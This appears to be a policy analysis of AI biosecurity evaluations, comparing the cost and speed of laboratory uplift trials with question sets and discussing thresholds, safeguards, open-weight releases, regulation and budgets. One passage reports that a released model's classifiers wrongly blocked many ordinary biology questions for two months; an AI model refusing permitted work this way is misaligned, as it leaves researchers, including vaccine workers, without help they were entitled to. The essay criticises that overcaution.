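Another laboratory trial would probably cost less than people expect. In February 2026, METR estimated that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, the Virology Capabilities Test $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. SecureBio describes a much wider gap between the two methods, with a question set costing tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a trial large enough to be informative costing millions. Neither source is neutral, since METR's author helped to run the trial and SecureBio builds question sets.

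Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the question sets. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, which cost about $1,240 each, and LAB-Bench has more than 2,400, at roughly $1,200 each. SecureBio's estimate is about right for a set of a few hundred questions, while METR's comparison looks most favourable to trials when the set is very large.

Question sets also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so a set that cost $2.9 million and lasts two years costs about $1.45 million a year. A set can become unable to rule out expert-level ability even sooner. When SecureBio announced the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025, o3 already scored twice the experts' average. SecureBio replies that evaluators can keep an unbroken record of progress by giving some models both the old set and its replacement. This works for comparing a model with the previous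 one, but a developer needs more than that comparison to decide whether the model is safe.

METR also argues that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so giving participants one more model is easy. But measuring that model's effect separately requires another group of participants. METR gives no breakdown of the $1.9 million, but if $1.1 million of it was fixed, the rest would come to about $5,200 per participant. A second group of 77 people, compared with the same control group, would then add about $0.4 million. Testing two models would cost $1.15 million per model, compared with $1.9 million for testing one.

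SecureBio is right that a finished question set is a much cheaper way to test each new model, although running it can still be expensive if the model works on each question for a long time.

### How long a trial takes

Time is a harder limit than money. A team of four spent over a year on the Active Site trial, including designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. The laboratory sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper by Hong and colleagues is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. By METR's count, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

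Developers typically have days or a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release. Eight weeks of sessions would not fit in that time, even if a laboratory, a team and 150 recruits were ready.

The most capable model doesn't stay the most capable for long, either. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 question sets and other tests into a single index. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, 17 models have led the index, for a median of about seven weeks. These figures somewhat exaggerate the turnover, because Epoch counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is within the margin of error. The index also covers all developers, so any one of them replaces its best model less often.

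According to Epoch's scores and release dates, a new model took the top score at least five times between the trial's first session and the paper's publication. o3, which participants could use from the start, has an Epoch score of 147. The best models available at publication scored about 156. That gap of about 9 points is slightly larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The delay matters more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. One reader of SecureBio's post pointed out that if a trial shows uplift from one model, its more capable successors presumably provide uplift too, and the question becomes whether their safeguards work. Such a result therefore stays useful for years. A reassuring result, like that of the only large trial so far, starts to go out of date when the next model comes out.

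Jasper Götting of SecureBio says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that a jump in hacking ability is easy to detect because evaluators can test it entirely on computers, whereas testing biological ability typically requires "costly and slow wet-lab experiments".

### Ways to make trials fit

METR draws five lessons from the trial:

- Rigorous trials don't fit release schedules, so they should run separately, perhaps twice a year, and serve as a check on the quick tests.
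- The main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially people who can manage complicated operations.
- Trials of more serious threats, such as AI models helping teams of experts to design new weapons, will be much harder to run, and researchers should start piloting them now.
- Trials have weaknesses of their own. For example, it may take months for users to learn to get the most from a model, or for other companies to build tools around it.
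- Developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

Under the proposal for a trial every six months, each trial would measure how much the current models help novices, and evaluators would also put those models through the quick tests. When a new model comes out between trials, the developer would run only the quick tests. If the new model's results are close to those of the models in the last trial, the developer assumes that it helps novices about as much. If they are much higher, the last trial is only weak evidence about the new model, and the developer has to be cautious.

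How well this works depends on how quickly researchers publish. The Active Site trial took about eight months from its first session to publication. If each trial took that long and a new one started every six months, the latest published result would concern models 8 to 14 months old. Publishing two months after the last session would reduce that age to 4 to 10 months. Developers could also see the results before publication, but outsiders could not check them.

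SecureBio expects researchers to be able to run perhaps one trial a year. It hopes to find "correlates of uplift" that would make each trial more useful. Looking for them requires reading the participants' conversations, which took until autumn 2026 for just one part of the Active Site trial.

METR also mentions a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting people and testing them as new models come out. Medical researchers use a similar design, the platform trial, to test several treatments against one control group. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 25% takes about 50 people per group. With a new leading model every seven weeks, the organisers would need about 370 people a year just for the groups that use models. They would also have to keep recruiting a control group, because the internet would have changed since earlier participants joined. At the Active Site trial's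 average of about $12,400 per participant, 370 people would cost $4.6 million. The true figure would be lower, because a permanent laboratory spreads its fixed costs over more participants. The results for each model would still arrive after its successor was released. METR suggests the design only for a period when decision-makers need constant evidence, and it seems too expensive for anything else.

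### Who should pay

METR suggests that AI companies pool their contributions, or that government AI institutes run the trials. If six developers shared the cost of two trials a year, each would pay about $630,000.

There is a good reason for sharing, because most of the benefit goes to people other than the developer. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues put the annual risk of a catastrophic outbreak at 0.3%, or 0.7% if a new trial found a fivefold uplift. Taken at face value, that is an extra 0.2 percentage points over six months. Suppose that a trial has a 10% chance of finding such an uplift, that stronger safeguards would then remove half of the extra risk, and that the outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected benefit over those six months is

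0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2% × $1 trillion = $100 million

That is about fifty times what the Active Site trial cost. The forecasts are uncertain, but the trial would still pay for itself even if they were fifty times too high. A single developer would get little of that benefit and might have to restrict its own product because of the results.

Pooled funding makes it harder for one company to withdraw its money from researchers who find something inconvenient. The conflict of interest remains, since all the contributors would like a reassuring result.

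If METR is right that skilled people are scarcer than money, more funding would not immediately produce more trials. METR's post also advertises jobs at Active Site, but its description of the work supports the claim. Four people had to handle laboratory design, ethics, recruitment and 153 participants, and very few people have done such work before. Regular funding would help mainly by keeping such a team together between trials.

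### Releases that a developer can't take back

Running trials after release assumes that the developer can act on the results, as METR explicitly states. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards later, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. This approach fails if the possible harm in those months is too great or the next trial is too far away.

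It also fails for open-weight models, because a developer can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded, so nobody can cut the period of uplift short when the result arrives. By the forecasters' figures, six months of fivefold uplift adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, while five years adds about 2 points.

A trial of a closed model could show whether the model's level of ability is dangerous before an open-weight model reaches that level. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on its index, so the trial would have to produce a result within about four months of starting. A trial that took eight months, as Active Site's did, would usually end after open models of similar ability were out. The four-month gap is also an average for general ability, and it could be smaller in biology, especially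 if someone trained an open model further on the subject.

A developer of open-weight models therefore needs its evidence before release. It could delay the release until a trial has finished, or publish only models that are clearly weaker than those already tested in a laboratory. The second option is cheaper and would still allow many useful releases, but it requires an earlier trial whose result was reassuring and is still current.

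### Building safeguards before the evidence is in

METR distinguishes between when a developer should start work on safeguards and when it must have them running reliably. The classifiers that block dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A developer that starts only when a trial finds uplift must either delay its products or leave a dangerous model available without safeguards.

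Starting early also lets the developer correct mistakes while less depends on the safeguards. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had mistakes of this kind. Its classifiers blocked many ordinary biology questions, and an update in August cut these false blocks by about 85%, according to Hindustan Times. The Irish Times reports that Fable passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic considers safer in those fields.

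For two months, then, many biologists got worse help than the model could have given them. This downside of precaution affects researchers who may be working on vaccines and treatments. Developers can reduce it with practice, but better tests alone would not have made the classifiers more accurate.

### Decisions without a conclusive test

Developers have already had to make these decisions on incomplete evidence. In May 2025, a month before the Active Site trial's first session, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 protections. These include filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic said it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold that requires these protections, though it had not concluded that the model had reached it.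 It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model.

A planning trial seems to have strongly influenced Anthropic's choice of safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The model's uplift ratio was about half the fivefold level that Anthropic associated with serious concern, which was still uncomfortably close. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 came out on the same day with a lower ratio, and Anthropic kept it under its ordinary safeguards. Because so few people take part in these trials, the difference between the two ratios was weak grounds for treating the models differently, but the question sets and experts' impressions also supported doing so.

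OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, while the Active Site participants were still in the laboratory. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software for its user, as having "High" biological and chemical capability. At that level, a model could meaningfully help a novice to create a known threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was acting as a precaution. Its evidence came mostly from question sets and testing by experts, which no longer gave a clear reason to place the agent below that level.

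Anthropic now uses two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In September 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, the same conclusion as for Claude Mythos 5 in June.

Troubleshooting question sets are relevant to CB-1, as are trials in which people plan to reconstruct an existing virus, because both concern known methods. Evaluators have much less evidence for CB-2. Steph Guerra of RAND told The Irish Times that running a study to show that AI can help build a novel influenza virus is "often not possible or advisable", because the work itself is dangerous. Evaluators therefore rely on written plans, such as those that ten biologists wrote with Claude Mythos Preview, and on experts' opinions of whether the plans would work. This makes a judgement that a model is below CB-2 less secure than the older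 judgements that models were below CB-1, which rested on low scores in easy tests.

### Intermediate warning levels

Anthropic has acknowledged that tests may not clearly separate safe models from dangerous ones, and that developers may spend a long time between the two. It also voluntarily introduced safeguards for Mythos 5 in response to both thresholds, although it had judged that the model was below CB-2. One critic of the current thresholds argues that developers should therefore add intermediate warning levels and commit in advance to safeguards for each.

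The critic's main point is that a threshold defined by a finished weapon makes "not reached" the easier conclusion, even for an honest developer. Showing that a model has reached the threshold requires evidence about every stage of the work, and nobody can test the whole process. To show that it hasn't, the developer only has to point to one stage where the evidence is missing or uncertain. Suppose there are five independent stages, and evaluators are 90% sure that the model can get someone through each of them. They can then be only 59% sure about the whole process. To be 95% sure, they would have to be about 99% sure of each stage.

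The developer would base intermediate levels on things it can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model, or how often a human has to correct the model. It would set the levels before seeing the results. Outsiders could see what the developer had promised, and it would have to justify not adding safeguards if a model reached a level.

The Active Site trial shows how much the choice of warning level could matter. Its main result gave no reason to act. But in cell culture, the group with AI models reached a 50% success rate nearly a third sooner than the control group, which would have triggered a warning level set at "a quarter faster at any core task".

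It is hard to say whether that would have been a useful warning or a false alarm, and the number of levels makes it harder. If a developer tracks five independent measures, and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm, there is a 41% chance of at least one false alarm. The first response to an alarm should therefore be modest, such as a larger trial of the task that triggered it or closer monitoring of biology requests. The developer should adopt expensive safeguards only if several measures trigger alarms.

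Developers can also change the levels, as Anthropic did with its threshold for critical failures, and having more levels gives them more opportunities to do so. The commitment would be worth little unless an outside body had to approve the changes. The proposal is still clearly better than thresholds that no test can show a model has reached.

### The European code and the British laboratory

The European Union's AI Act already puts some outside pressure on these decisions. Developers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires every signatory to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others.

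The code calls for evaluations that are at least state of the art. Developers can choose among methods such as question sets, longer tasks, adversarial testing, human uplift studies and, for classified subjects, substitute tests. They must test rigorously and put as much effort into bringing out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker could. They must also involve independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

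Signatories can run lighter, automated tests during development and save the full evaluation for certain points, including release. They must also update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, again with exceptions. METR's twice-yearly trials would fit this schedule well. But a developer could probably meet the requirement with new question-set results, because uplift studies are only one of the examples the code gives. If regulators came to regard a recent laboratory trial as part of the state of the art, the code could create steady demand for such trials without being amended.

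The UK has put public money into the field, though less of it may go to trials than the headlines suggest. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI and Anthropic's contribution to the new AI Biosecurity Lab consists of computing and model credits, access to their models and technical support, so it can't pay for laboratory space or participants. The lab will be an independent non-profit, and its first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

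These tasks use AI to defend against disease and don't test whether AI helps attackers. The lab's mission includes understanding and preventing risks that AI creates, so it could take on uplift trials later, but it depends on two developers for model access, which would make it awkward for the lab to judge their products. The AI Security Institute is more likely to run such trials. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the same package gives the institute an additional £120 million for testing and research. A twentieth of that would pay for three trials the size of Active Site's.

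### What to buy with two budgets

A developer with a new closed model, $200,000 and two weeks until the planned release has no time to recruit people for a laboratory trial or to build a question set. It could run a small planning trial with a few biologists, but it would learn very little from ten people per group, and Anthropic's results suggest that the model's own plans would be about as good. The prices here and for the larger budget are rough estimates.

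| Test | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Existing question sets and longer computer tasks, with safeguards off | Several runs of each | $30,000 |
| Elicitation | Specialists and engineers for two weeks | $50,000 |
| Plans written by the model alone | 20 plans, three markers each, four hours per marker at $200 an hour | $48,000 |
| Questions from novices in earlier trials | 200 questions, two markers each, half an hour per marker at $150 an hour | $30,000 |
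| Repeat tests of surprising results | | $42,000 |

The question sets should include the hardest ones available, because the easier ones no longer distinguish between models. The novices' questions show whether the model still has trouble with badly worded questions, as the 2025 models did. If the developer can't get novices' questions from an earlier trial, it should spend the money on more plans.

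These tests can show whether the new model is much more capable than the last one, but not that it is harmless. Even if all 20 plans contained a critical failure, the true share of workable plans could be as high as 14%. If the new model isn't much more capable and no plan looks workable, the developer can reasonably release it with the same safeguards. If it is much more capable, or if any plan looks workable, the developer should release it only with stronger safeguards and enter it in the next laboratory trial. For an open-weight model, either of those findings is a reason to postpone the release.

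The best use of a year and $3 million is a laboratory trial with three groups of 60 novices. The first group would have only the internet, the second would have the internet and a single fixed model, and the third would have the internet and human experts on a messaging service. Sixty people per group are enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 6% to 25%, but far too few to detect a doubling to 12%. Using one model instead of a choice of several would let evaluators relate the result to that model's scores on the quick tests.

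| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | 180 people at Active Site's average of $12,400 | $2.23 million |
| Human advisers | Three on duty for 39 four-hour sessions at $150 an hour | $0.07 million |
| New private question set, based on the novices' conversations | About the price of the Virology Capabilities Test | $0.4 million |
| Analysis of the conversations | 1,000 hours at $150 an hour | $0.15 million |
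| Pilot of a crossover trial | 20 experts, two 16-hour tasks each, at $150 an hour | $0.1 million |

This comes to $2.95 million and leaves almost nothing for emergencies. But the trial itself should cost less than the table assumes if the organisers reuse Active Site's tasks, which they would have to do anyway to finish within a year. A new team starting from nothing would probably still be designing tasks after several months, and would do better to spend the year on pilots.

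An organiser cutting costs would drop the group with human advisers first, since it doesn't test any particular model. That would allow 90 people in each of the other two groups, which still wouldn't be enough to detect a doubling from 6%. The human-adviser group would show whether remote advice can get novices through the work at all, and that result would still be useful when the next model came out.
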